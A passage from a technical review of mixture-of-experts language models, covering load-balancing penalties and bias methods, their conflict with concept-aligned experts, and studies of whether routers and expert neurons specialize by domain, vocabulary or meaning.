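In practice, the coordinates of ordinary models are not completely arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives two reasons: normalization layers scale each coordinate separately, and so does Adam, the usual training algorithm, when it updates the weights. The effect is small, however. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ordinary language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another and checked the match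 on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The rotation lowered it for every pair of models, so the original axes do have some special status.

The rotation control of Mankash and colleagues suggests the same. Arbitrary directions in the dense model and the standard mixture give the same scores of 0.375 and 0.268, so the comparison is between units that MoWE was built around and units with no particular role. It tests whether a reader can interpret a layer's output coordinates directly, which is a practical question. It supports the claim that sparse routing does not produce readable output coordinates, but not the claim that it fails to produce readable experts or neurons.

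The standard mixture is a close match for MoWE, with the same number of experts, of the same width, and the same number selected per token. It would be simple to test its experts by ranking passages by the size of each expert's weighted output and scoring the experts with the same judge. Mankash and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they have published the trained models. If the standard experts also scored about 0.5, private coordinates would make experts easier to read off and edit, but not more monosemantic, and the higher loss would be harder to justify.

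## Load balancing against concept-aligned experts

An expert can represent a single concept only if the router sends it that concept's tokens and few others. Some concepts occur far more often than others, yet training usually pushes the router to use all experts about equally. How badly these two aims conflict depends on the number of experts and on how much text their use must be balanced over.

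### Expert collapse and the standard penalty

Without balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a problem researchers call expert collapse. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more. The rarely used experts take up memory but learn little, and the remaining few have to cover every concept.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss. Chaudhari and colleagues, who studied superposition in toy mixtures, give it as

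L = αN Σ fₑPₑ, summed over all N experts.

Here fₑ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert e. Pₑ is the average probability that the router gives expert e, with the softmax taken over all N experts, selected or not. If the router selects several experts per token, fₑ is usually the expert's share of all selections, so the shares still sum to 1. The constant α sets the penalty's strength and is 0.01 in the toy networks. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the comparison between dense networks and mixtures used this penalty, but the phase-change experiments did use it.

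Training can't adjust fₑ directly, because a count of selections has no useful gradient. It therefore treats fₑ as fixed and changes Pₑ. Each unit of Pₑ adds αNfₑ to the loss, so probability on a busy expert adds more.

### One expert for each concept

Suppose a layer has four experts and the text has four concepts, which make up 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent of the tokens. If each concept has its own expert and the router is certain of every choice, Pₑ equals fₑ and the penalty is

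4α × (0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 1.70α.

With even use, the balancing loss would be 4α × 4 × 0.25² = 1.00α. To achieve this, the router has to move 35 percent of all tokens away from the first expert, sending 20 percent of all tokens to the fourth. The fourth expert then handles four tokens of the most common concept for every token of its own concept.

The penalty on any single token is small. It is 2.4α for a token sent to the first expert and 0.2α for one sent to the fourth, so with α = 0.01, moving a token from the first to the fourth lowers the penalty by 0.022. Training favours the move unless it raises the token's prediction loss by more than that. The language models of Mankash and colleagues had average losses above 2, so a concept can keep its own expert if it clearly benefits from one, but probably not if several experts handle it about equally well. *Distributionally Robust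 Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the same trade-off. A larger α makes use more even but can harm prediction when the penalty's gradients conflict with specialization.

The router can also lower the penalty without moving any tokens, by making its probabilities more even. If it gives each token's own expert a probability of 0.28 and the other three 0.24 each, it still selects the same experts, but the penalty falls from 1.70α to 1.03α. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the experts are used evenly. If the average probabilities are all equal, the penalty is the same however uneven the selections are. Even then, its gradient still lowers the busiest expert's probability, so *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) goes too far in concluding that the penalty fails to push towards balance in this case.

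### What more experts solve

With 20 experts, the router can balance the load and keep the experts aligned with the concepts by assigning 12 experts to the most common concept, four to the second, three to the third and one to the rarest. Each expert then receives 5 percent of the tokens, and the penalty is 20α × 20 × 0.05² = 1.00α.

This doesn't determine how the 12 experts divide their concept, because the penalty is the same for any division into equal parts. If the concept is source code, the router might split it by programming language, which a person could understand, or in some way that no one could describe.

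Rare concepts are a harder problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates about 6 percent of its experts on each token, so an evenly used expert can be devoted to one concept only if that concept is present in about 6 percent of tokens. An evenly used PEER expert runs on about one token in 8,000, but a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would still make up less than 1 percent of the tokens it processes. Concepts that occur less often than an expert runs have to share one, and Lasy and colleagues' argument suggests that unrelated concepts can share with the least harm.

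*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) gives a proof that balance and specialization are compatible when k = 1. One can divide a batch into equal groups of tokens and find router directions that produce this division, even if the experts are orthogonal. But the proof allows any choice of equal groups, and real concepts have fixed sizes, so it doesn't show that balanced groups can match concepts.

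### Balance for hardware and balance for training

Engineers want to balance the load across experts for two reasons. Large models spread their experts over many devices, and each computation step takes as long as the busiest device needs, so efficiency requires an even load at every step. Each expert also needs enough tokens to train on, but only over the whole run, so its load can vary widely from one passage to the next.

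The hardware doesn't need every expert to be equally busy. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V2, which balances experts, devices and communication separately. If a device holds several experts, only its total load has to be close to that of the other devices. In the example with four concepts, one device could hold the first expert and carry 60 percent of the load, while another held the remaining three and carried 40 percent. The busier device would be 20 percent above the average device load, although the busiest expert is 140 percent above the average expert load.

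### Balancing over more varied text

Most training software computes the load-balancing penalty separately for each micro-batch, the few sequences that a device processes at once. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this prevents experts from specializing, because a micro-batch often comes from a single domain.

A model with two experts might process two micro-batches, one of French text and one of source code. If each expert takes one subject, all the tokens in each micro-batch go to a single expert, and the per-micro-batch penalty is 2α, the highest possible for two experts. Computed over both micro-batches together, the penalty is α, because each expert receives half the tokens. The per-micro-batch penalty therefore pushes the router to send half the French text to the code expert, even though the load is perfectly balanced overall.

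Qiu and colleagues instead computed the shares fₑ over the global batch, which contains all the sequences used for one update of the weights. This only requires the devices to exchange one count per expert. When there were too few devices to process the whole batch at once, the researchers used a buffer to add up the counts from successive micro-batches. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

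| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences per balance calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120B | 4 | 8.167 |
| | | 512 | 8.038 |
| 15B / 2.5B | 400B | 16 | 5.778 |
| | | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 | 5.862 |
| | | 128, with buffer | 5.779 |

A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied text. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed fₑ from only as many tokens as a micro-batch contains, drawn at random from the global batch. The smallest model then reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch, so the variety of the text accounts for nearly all the gain. Reducing α, the weight of the micro-batch penalty, to an eighth of its value lowered perplexity only to 8.159, so a small α is a poor substitute for balancing over varied text.

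The choice of balancing method also matters early in training. In a run of 100,000 steps, the smallest model reached a perplexity of 7.383 with micro-batch balancing and 7.199 with global balancing. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, which is only part of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues think routing had largely settled by then.

One study of specialization measured how often the router selected each expert on text from different domains. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15 percent of the tokens in code or mathematics. With global balancing, many ran on more than 20 percent of the tokens in mathematics. The router selected similar experts for several collections of Chinese text, and these hardly overlapped with the experts it selected for code.

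Qiu and colleagues call this specialization interpretable, but measured only how often each expert was selected and acknowledge doing no stricter validation. An expert that runs on a fifth of mathematical tokens might respond to digits, to a kind of notation or to several unrelated things. The experiments are good evidence that global balancing lets experts specialize by domain, which micro-batch balancing largely prevents, but they do not test whether any expert represents one concept.

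Global balancing made each training step of the largest model 5.8 percent slower, mainly because the load within a step was less even. Adding a micro-batch penalty with 1 percent of the global penalty's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. A weak micro-batch penalty is therefore enough for hardware efficiency, and the global penalty can keep all the experts in training.

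### Adjusting selection without a penalty

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with an adjustable bias bᵢ for each expert. The router selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but computes their routing weights from the original scores sᵢ. After every batch, the bias falls by 0.001 for each overloaded expert and rises by 0.001 for each underused one. The bias has no gradient, so it can't directly interfere with learning to predict text.

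This balancing method still forces the router to move tokens. Suppose a token of the most common concept scores 0.9 with the first expert and 0.5 with the fourth. As long as the first is overloaded and the fourth underused, the method narrows the gap by 0.002 per batch. If the underlying scores stay the same, the token changes experts after about 200 batches. Tokens with a weaker preference move sooner, which should do less damage than moving tokens at random. But four evenly used experts can't match four concepts with shares of 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent.

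Wang and colleagues measured balance by the maximal violation, which is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, divided by the average. It is 1.4 for the four aligned experts in the example. In their one-billion-parameter model, the bias reduced the maximal violation from 0.72 to 0.04 and perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. In a three-billion-parameter model, the violation fell from 0.52 to 0.04 and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. They did not examine what the experts respond to.

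The amount of text over which the router balances load seems to matter more than whether it uses a penalty or a bias. When Qiu and colleagues tried the bias method on their smallest model, perplexity fell from 8.521 with four sequences to 8.080 with 512, still slightly worse than the penalty's 8.038. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives validation losses for three methods.

| Balancing method | Loss, 1B model | Loss, 3B model |
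|---|---|---|
| Penalty within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Penalty over the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Bias | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The report also compares expert use on three domains of the Pile, a large text collection, and finds clearer specialization with the bias method than with a penalty. Like Qiu and colleagues' evidence, this comparison concerns how often experts run on broad kinds of text. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on the bias but keeps a very weak balancing penalty within each sequence.

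Expert Choice routing guarantees perfect balance by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens. Whether an expert selects a token can then depend on later tokens, which a language model should not have access to when it is trained to predict them. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two of them active per token on average, could leak more than 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token. Like the penalty, equal quotas would also conflict with concepts that occur at unequal rates.

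### Making experts differ from one another

The methods so far control how many tokens each expert receives. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard penalty and adds two terms meant to make the experts more distinct.

The first term, an orthogonality loss, takes the experts selected for a token, projects each one's output onto each of the others', and adds up the squared lengths of the projections. For outputs of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the squared length is 0.36 in each direction, and for outputs at right angles it is zero. This loss acts on the outputs themselves, unlike Kim's penalty. The second term rewards variation in an expert's routing weights from token to token, which pushes the router to give each expert high weights on some tokens and low weights on others.

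Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three existing mixture-of-experts models on 6,000 examples for each benchmark. Their method had the highest score in most of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. It reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45 percent and hardly changed the load balance. The specialization metrics measure how clearly tokens cluster by expert, how much the experts overlap and how much routing weights vary, but not whether an expert's tokens share a concept. An expert that handles both French grammar and chess openings could have outputs orthogonal to those of every other expert and still be polysemantic.

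Their evidence that the standard penalty makes experts more alike is also unclear. They report better clustering and more varied routing weights with the penalty than without any added losses, but conclude that the experts were more distinct without it. Either they reversed the comparison by mistake or the numbers contradict their conclusion. The penalty's effect on balance is clearer. In one model, the maximal violation was 6.14 without the penalty and 2.48 with it.

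Some designs also include shared experts, which run on every token. They are meant to learn what is useful for all tokens, such as basic grammar, so that the other experts can specialize. But the router still has to select k of the other experts for every token, so the pressure to use those experts evenly remains. Shared experts also act as a small dense layer, with no routing to narrow what they respond to. Qiu and colleagues used shared experts in their models, as did Wang and colleagues, but both groups compared balancing methods and did not test what the shared experts contribute.

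### Balancing in Monet and MoE-X

Because Monet runs all its parts on every token, balance matters only for training. Park and colleagues use two losses, which they compute for each list of 512 parts and average over the heads and both lists:

uniformity = −(1/512) Σ ln p̄ᵢ, and ambiguity = 1 − max pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the weight of part i on one token, and p̄ᵢ is its average over many tokens. The printed formula for uniformity omits this average, but without it the loss would be infinite whenever a part is not selected.

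The uniformity loss is lowest, at ln 512 or 6.24, when all parts have the same average weight. Because of the logarithm, it grows without limit as any part's average weight approaches zero. The standard penalty increases much less when an expert goes unused. If the router in the four-concept example stopped using the fourth expert and sent its tokens to the second, the penalty would rise only from 1.70α to 1.78α.

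Ambiguity is low when one part in each list has most of the weight. In the earlier Monet layer example, the two lists had weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.6, 0.4), so their ambiguities are 0.25 and 0.40. Park and colleagues multiplied both losses by the same number λ and tried four values of λ in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The last column gives average benchmark accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

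| λ | Uniformity | Ambiguity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

Even without the losses, uniformity is only about 0.2 above its minimum. Monet's batch normalization probably helps, as PEER's does, by letting every part pass the cutoff about equally often.

The losses change ambiguity much more. Without the losses, the leading part has on average 39 percent of the weight in its list. This rises to 50 percent at λ = 0.001 and 74 percent at λ = 0.005. The strongest setting should therefore make a token's routing easier to read, but its accuracy is 0.008 lower than at λ = 0.001, which Park and colleagues chose because it had the highest accuracy.

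They believe low ambiguity makes experts more distinct and interpretable, but they did not measure interpretability in the ablation. They did not repeat the deletion tests at other values of λ, and because they always changed both losses together, the separate effect of each is unknown. Low ambiguity means only that the router assigns tokens with high confidence, and it could send both "tortoise" and "tortured" to the same expert with complete confidence.

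The uniformity loss also applies to parts, while Park and colleagues interpret pairs of parts. If half the tokens use pair (1, 1) and the other half use (2, 2), all four parts are used equally often, but pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are never used. Pairs can therefore differ in frequency, as concepts do, although the parts still have to be used about equally often.

In MoE-X's chess models, Yang and colleagues set the weight of the balancing loss to 0.001, a tenth of its value in the toy networks. They don't report varying it, so its effect on their interpretability scores is unknown. If the router used their eight experts evenly, each would run on a quarter of all tokens, far too many for an expert that responds only to something as specific as a white knight on f3. But Yang and colleagues look for concepts in the hidden neurons, and the balancing loss doesn't force these to be equally active,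 so a neuron for a rare position can stay at zero on most of the tokens its expert receives.

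## What routers in ordinary models sort tokens by

Developers train ordinary mixtures of experts to predict text, and the training loss does not reward experts for matching concepts that a person can name. Some experts may still come to match such concepts, because an expert that receives similar tokens can learn to process them well. Researchers have looked for these experts since 2017 and have found, depending on the study, that routers sort tokens by subject, vocabulary or meaning, by long lists of unrelated features, or hardly at all.

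### Early findings

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced the modern form of the layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), where they also examined a translation model with 2,048 experts. One expert was active when the word "a" introduced the object of a phrase about importance or leadership. In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and colleagues reported experts for broader categories, such as punctuation and numbers.

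Later studies of language models looked for experts on whole topics and mostly failed to find them. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) compared how Mixtral routes text from different parts of the Pile, such as scientific papers and code. It found no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely. *OpenMoE* (Xue et al., 2024) found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task. The model's experts responded to particular tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs.

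Results were clearer for image models than for language models. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues found that experts in the deeper layers each handled a few classes of image. Oldfield and colleagues later found much the same in their multilinear mixture of experts. The class labels in both models' training data encourage this division, and language models are trained without such labels.

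### One routing table, several answers

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, a layer might select two of four experts while processing a text made of two-token passages. Half the passages are "cell." from biology and half are "court." from law. The table gives the routing weights.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
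| "cell" in biology | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| full stop in biology | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "court" in law | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| full stop in law | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Expert 3 looks like a biology specialist when its tokens are counted by domain, since it runs on half the biology tokens and no legal ones. Counting by token instead makes it an expert for the word "cell". Deciding between these descriptions would require another biological word or a legal passage about a prison cell.

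The layer looks much less specialized when researchers measure it by routing weight, because expert 1 gets 70 percent of the weight in both biology and law. If they record only the last token of each passage, they find no specialization, because the same two experts have the same weights in both subjects.

A later layer's router could sort the same tokens differently, because attention may by then have carried the subject of the passage into the full stop's vector. If that router sends the full stop to experts 1 and 3 in biology and to experts 1 and 4 in law, the two subjects share only one of the three experts used at the end of a passage.

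Tokens also share experts by chance. If the router used all experts equally, two unrelated tokens would share k²/N experts on average, which is one in this layer (k = 2, N = 4). But expert 1 runs on every token, expert 2 on half of them, and experts 3 and 4 on a quarter each. If expert i runs on a fraction rᵢ of tokens, two randomly chosen tokens share Σ rᵢ² experts on average, here 1 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 1.38. Under a baseline that assumes equal use, the extra 0.38 would be wrongly attributed to something the tokens have in common.

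A frequency-matched baseline controls for frequency by comparing experts, or tokens, that are equally common. Deletion tests like those on Monet also need one. Ternovtsii and Bilak used such a control when they compared function words with equally common content words, but few studies of large models do.

### Domains and vocabulary

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues measured specialization by domain and by vocabulary in *OLMoE* (2024). The model selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so if it used them evenly, each expert would run on 12.5 percent of the tokens from any source. Some experts ran far more often than that on scientific papers or code. The router also sent many words to mostly the same experts each time they appeared. Both patterns were stronger than in Mixtral.

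This seems to conflict with the deletion study by Park and colleagues, which found OLMoE's routing weights spread evenly over academic subjects. Both findings would fit a router that sorts by vocabulary, since it would separate code from prose but route biology and history questions alike.

In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), Dai, Deng and colleagues split experts into smaller ones and then disabled those the router scored highest. The loss rose more than in a comparable model with larger experts, so the remaining experts could not easily replace the missing ones. This is evidence that the experts learned different things, but it does not show what they learned.

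An expert that runs on nearly all the tokens of one domain may still mostly process tokens from other domains. Suppose Spanish makes up 1 percent of a text, and an expert runs on 90 percent of the Spanish tokens but on 12.5 percent of all tokens. Spanish accounts for only 7.2 percent of the tokens it processes (0.9 × 0.01 / 0.125). Lasy and colleagues make this point about several recent results, including one in which deleting a small set of experts switched a model's refusals on or off. Those experts clearly take part in refusing, but they may have many other roles.

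Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens. Most of these ratios were close to 1, as expected if routing doesn't depend on the source. Some experts had much higher ratios for code or scientific papers, so a study that presents only selected experts could easily give the impression that experts generally specialize by source.

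Their results on vocabulary give more support to the earlier studies. They tried to predict whether each expert runs on a token, first from the token alone, then from the token and the one before it, and finally from the active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives F1 scores averaged over experts. Both models activate an eighth of their experts, so always predicting that an expert runs would score about 0.22.

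| Model and layer | Token | Token and previous token | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 11 | 0.564 | 0.633 | 0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

In OLMoE, the token alone predicts routing fairly well. In gpt-oss-20b, it works best in the earliest layer tested and barely beats always guessing "yes" in layer 12, where the latents do far better. OpenMoE's conclusion that routing depends on token identity therefore holds much more for some models and layers than for others.

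### Meaning in context

The latents' advantage suggests that context affects routing. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a word's meaning also affects it. They studied six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, with 8 to 256 routed experts per layer.

The first test used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. For example, "carry" means one thing in a sentence about camping gear and another in a sentence about sound over water. The second test kept the sentence and changed the word, replacing "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either "splendid", which means nearly the same, or "notable", which doesn't. In both tests, the prompt asked for a definition of the word and included the start of an answer,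 which repeated the word.

If two inputs share o of their k selected experts, their normalized overlap is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The overlap score is 0 when two inputs share as many experts as expected under equal use, and 1 when their selections are identical. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts, so the expected overlap, k²/N, is 0.25. Two inputs with six experts in common therefore score (6 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.74.

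In all six models and both tests, inputs with the same meaning had significantly more experts in common. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and generally larger in larger models. However, the differences were small, around 0.06 or less. In DeepSeek-R1, 0.06 would be about half an expert out of eight.

Olson and colleagues' baseline assumes that all experts are used equally, so it probably understates how many experts two inputs share by chance. This doesn't explain the difference between same and different meanings, because correcting it would affect both equally. Other differences between the inputs could matter more, since sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be about more similar subjects, and the substitutes in the second test may differ in frequency or spelling as well as meaning. Each test controls for the differences that the other doesn't, so their agreement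 is fairly good evidence that meaning affects routing to some extent.

However, this is weak evidence for concept experts, because two senses of "carry" can lead to slightly different selections even if every expert involved also handles hundreds of unrelated words. The prompts may also exaggerate the effect, since they ask the model to define the word, which makes its sense matter more than in ordinary text.

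### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, handles most of the processing in every domain. They grouped the subjects of MMLU into nine domains and studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 experts and also runs two shared ones.

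For each question, they recorded the routing weights at the last token and averaged them within each domain. An expert became a candidate for the committee if it was among the top k in more than 80 percent of the domains. They kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with a stable rank. The committees had one to five members per layer, not counting the shared experts.

The top experts for different domains overlapped heavily. The number of experts that two domains shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. For random sets of 8 out of 64 experts, the average would be roughly 0.07.

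The committees' striking shares of the routing weight follow largely from this overlap. If the same k experts ran on every question with equal weights, any c of them would receive c/k of the weight.

| Model and layer | Committee members | Share of routing weight (%) | Share with equal weights, c/k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
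| OLMoE, 8 | 2 | 29.7 | 25.0 |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 46 | 3 | 50.9 | 37.5 |

The claim that the committee consistently takes most of the weight is also too strong. It gets more than half of the weight in 10 of 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none of 16 in OLMoE. Wang and colleagues report that routing is most unequal in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a Gini coefficient of 0.947 (0 means equal shares and 1 means one expert has everything). But if k of the N experts share the weight equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − k/N, which is already 0.938 in that model.

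The main finding is therefore that almost the same experts run at the end of every question. This may be because prompts for multiple-choice tests usually end with the same words, so a router that responds to tokens or their position would choose the same experts whatever the subject, as in the toy table. The committee is very unlikely to be as dominant on all text. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert has 21.5 percent of the weight, about 14 times an equal share, and load balancing should prevent such a concentration over the training text as a whole.

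Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web passages in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12 to 66 percent of the weight in the 14 layers they list. So small committees also form without the multiple-choice format, though their membership seems to depend on the text. In these 14 layers, only 8 of the 32 committee members from MMLU are also on the committee for web text, although chance would give about one. Membership also changes with k in OLMoE, where only 39 percent of the original members remain at k = 6 and fewer than 30 percent at k = 12.

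Wang and colleagues found that question words such as "which" and "suppose", and common words such as "the" and "in", repeatedly activate the same committee members across domains, while technical terms are spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts supply knowledge. But the pattern could reflect word frequency, because question words and articles are very frequent in a test made of questions, and they were not compared with equally frequent content words.

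They also deleted the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and repeated MMLU.

| Layer without its committee | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39 | 58 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 10 | 9 | 55 | 36 |
| 26 | 3 | 59 | 38 |

These experts are clearly important, especially since the committee in layer 10 is a single expert. But after the deletion in layer 26, only about 5 percent of the model's answers were correct, while guessing among the options would get about a quarter right. The model may therefore have lost the ability to give its answer in the right form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these deletions with deletions of random or equally used experts. Without that comparison, the damage doesn't show that the committee has a special role in reasoning.

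### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues suggest why experts can have clear preferences but no clear subject. Text contains far more fine-grained categories, or "micro-domains", than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and a single label covers them all. Under their superposed specialization hypothesis, the micro-domains are unrelated, and only a list can describe them. They expect superposed specialization because unrelated features interfere less and balancing load over small batches splits subjects between experts.

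Their method, RouterInterp, uses sparse autoencoder latents as stand-ins for micro-domains. To find the latents that matter for expert i, it first calculates how close the expert is to the selection threshold:

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ,

where sᵢ is the expert's score and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if this margin is positive. In the toy layer from the first section, the scores were 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, with k = 2. For expert 3, the second-highest score among the others is 0.5, so its margin is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

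The method then estimates how much each active latent adds to the margin by multiplying the latent's activation by the rate at which the margin grows along its direction. If a latent adds 0.8 to the margin of expert 3, removing it would lower the margin to about −0.3, and expert 2 would run instead. Each latent's final score for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens that reach that expert, minus the same average on tokens that don't. The method assigns each latent to at most one expert.

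A single expert can respond to a mix of tokens. One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", punctuation in code and citations, the last parts of brand names, and words for electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

In Lasy and colleagues' grouping test, which covers all the experts in a layer, each expert's top 20 latents fell into an average of about 11 out of roughly 50 groups of meaning. They assume that a domain specialist's latents would all fall into one group. This is too strict, since an expert devoted to source code could easily span several groups.

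The random baseline assumes groups of equal size. If five large groups held half the latents, 20 random latents would fall into only about 13.4 groups instead of 16.6, and the experts would be closer to random than the comparison suggests. Shuffling the selected latents among the experts would give a fairer baseline. Still, an average of about 11 groups is hard to reconcile with one concept per expert.

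Routing also depends on many latents. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score for predicting routing is 0.185 when the classifier uses only the strongest latent on each token, 0.632 with 32 latents and 0.730 with all 128. Some of this increase may come from including weak latents that matter for routing. The score is only 0.586 with 128 of the residual stream's own coordinates, so the latents contain information about routing that arbitrary coordinates don't.

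To get descriptions of experts that a person could use, Lasy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 describe each expert from its top 45 latents. For each latent, they showed the model passages in which the latent was active and the expert ran, and others in which the latent was active but the expert did not run. GPT-5.6 Luna then used the description to decide which of 100 new passages activated the expert. Only 15 did, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26.

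| Basis for describing the expert | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of its 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages with its largest weighted outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

RouterInterp is clearly the best of the three. It beats the lookup list, which is a baseline for vocabulary, so its descriptions capture more than common tokens. However, its typical precision in gpt-oss-20b was 0.47, so more than half the passages that matched a description had not activated the expert. The descriptions are also long, and going from 25 to 45 latents added about 90 tokens to the average description but raised the score by only about 0.03.

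An expert with unrelated inputs could still perform the same kind of operation on all of them. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it, because their method shows only which tokens reach an expert, not what the expert does with them. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, while Ye and colleagues find a common function only in paths through several layers.

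## Whether experts in trained models are easier to interpret than dense layers

In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Herbst and colleagues examined the neurons and outputs of experts in ordinary trained models. They conclude that an expert's neurons are less polysemantic than those of a dense layer, and that a whole expert performs a narrow task that a short label can describe.

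### Predicting a property from one neuron

Their test for neurons is k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A sparse probe is a linear probe that predicts whether a token has some property, such as being a number, from only k neurons. (This k counts neurons, not selected experts.) To choose the neurons, the method compares each neuron's average activation on tokens with and without the property:

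aⱼ = |average of hⱼ with the property − average of hⱼ without it|,

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j. It keeps the neurons with the largest differences and trains the classifier on those alone. If one neuron predicts the property about as well as 64 do, the layer probably has a neuron for it. If the score keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons, the layer spreads the property over many of them.

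Herbst and colleagues probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models for 58 properties: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX such as superscripts, 20 features of code such as loops, and 10 features of plain text such as capital letters. They collected 5,000 tokens per property, half with it and half without, and held back a quarter for testing. They probed every layer in each dense model and every expert in every layer of each mixture. Each expert's probe used only the tokens routed to that expert. They reported the F1 score of the best layer or expert.

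The mixtures scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters in all four groups of properties. The gap was largest with a single neuron (k = 1), where the best expert often had a nearly perfect score. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active ones. Among the mixtures, scores rose as the active fraction fell, from Mixtral at 0.25 to Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 0.06, which is consistent with the results from Chaudhari and colleagues' toy networks.

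The differences are smaller than the description suggests. Average scores in the main plots range from roughly 0.8 to 1, so dense models also have fairly good single neurons for most of these properties. However, always answering "yes" on a balanced set of tokens already scores 0.67. An earlier version of the paper called the reduced polysemanticity "a direct result of architectural sparsity", but the published version claims only that sparsity explains it better than total parameter count alone.

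### Tokens that the router has already sorted

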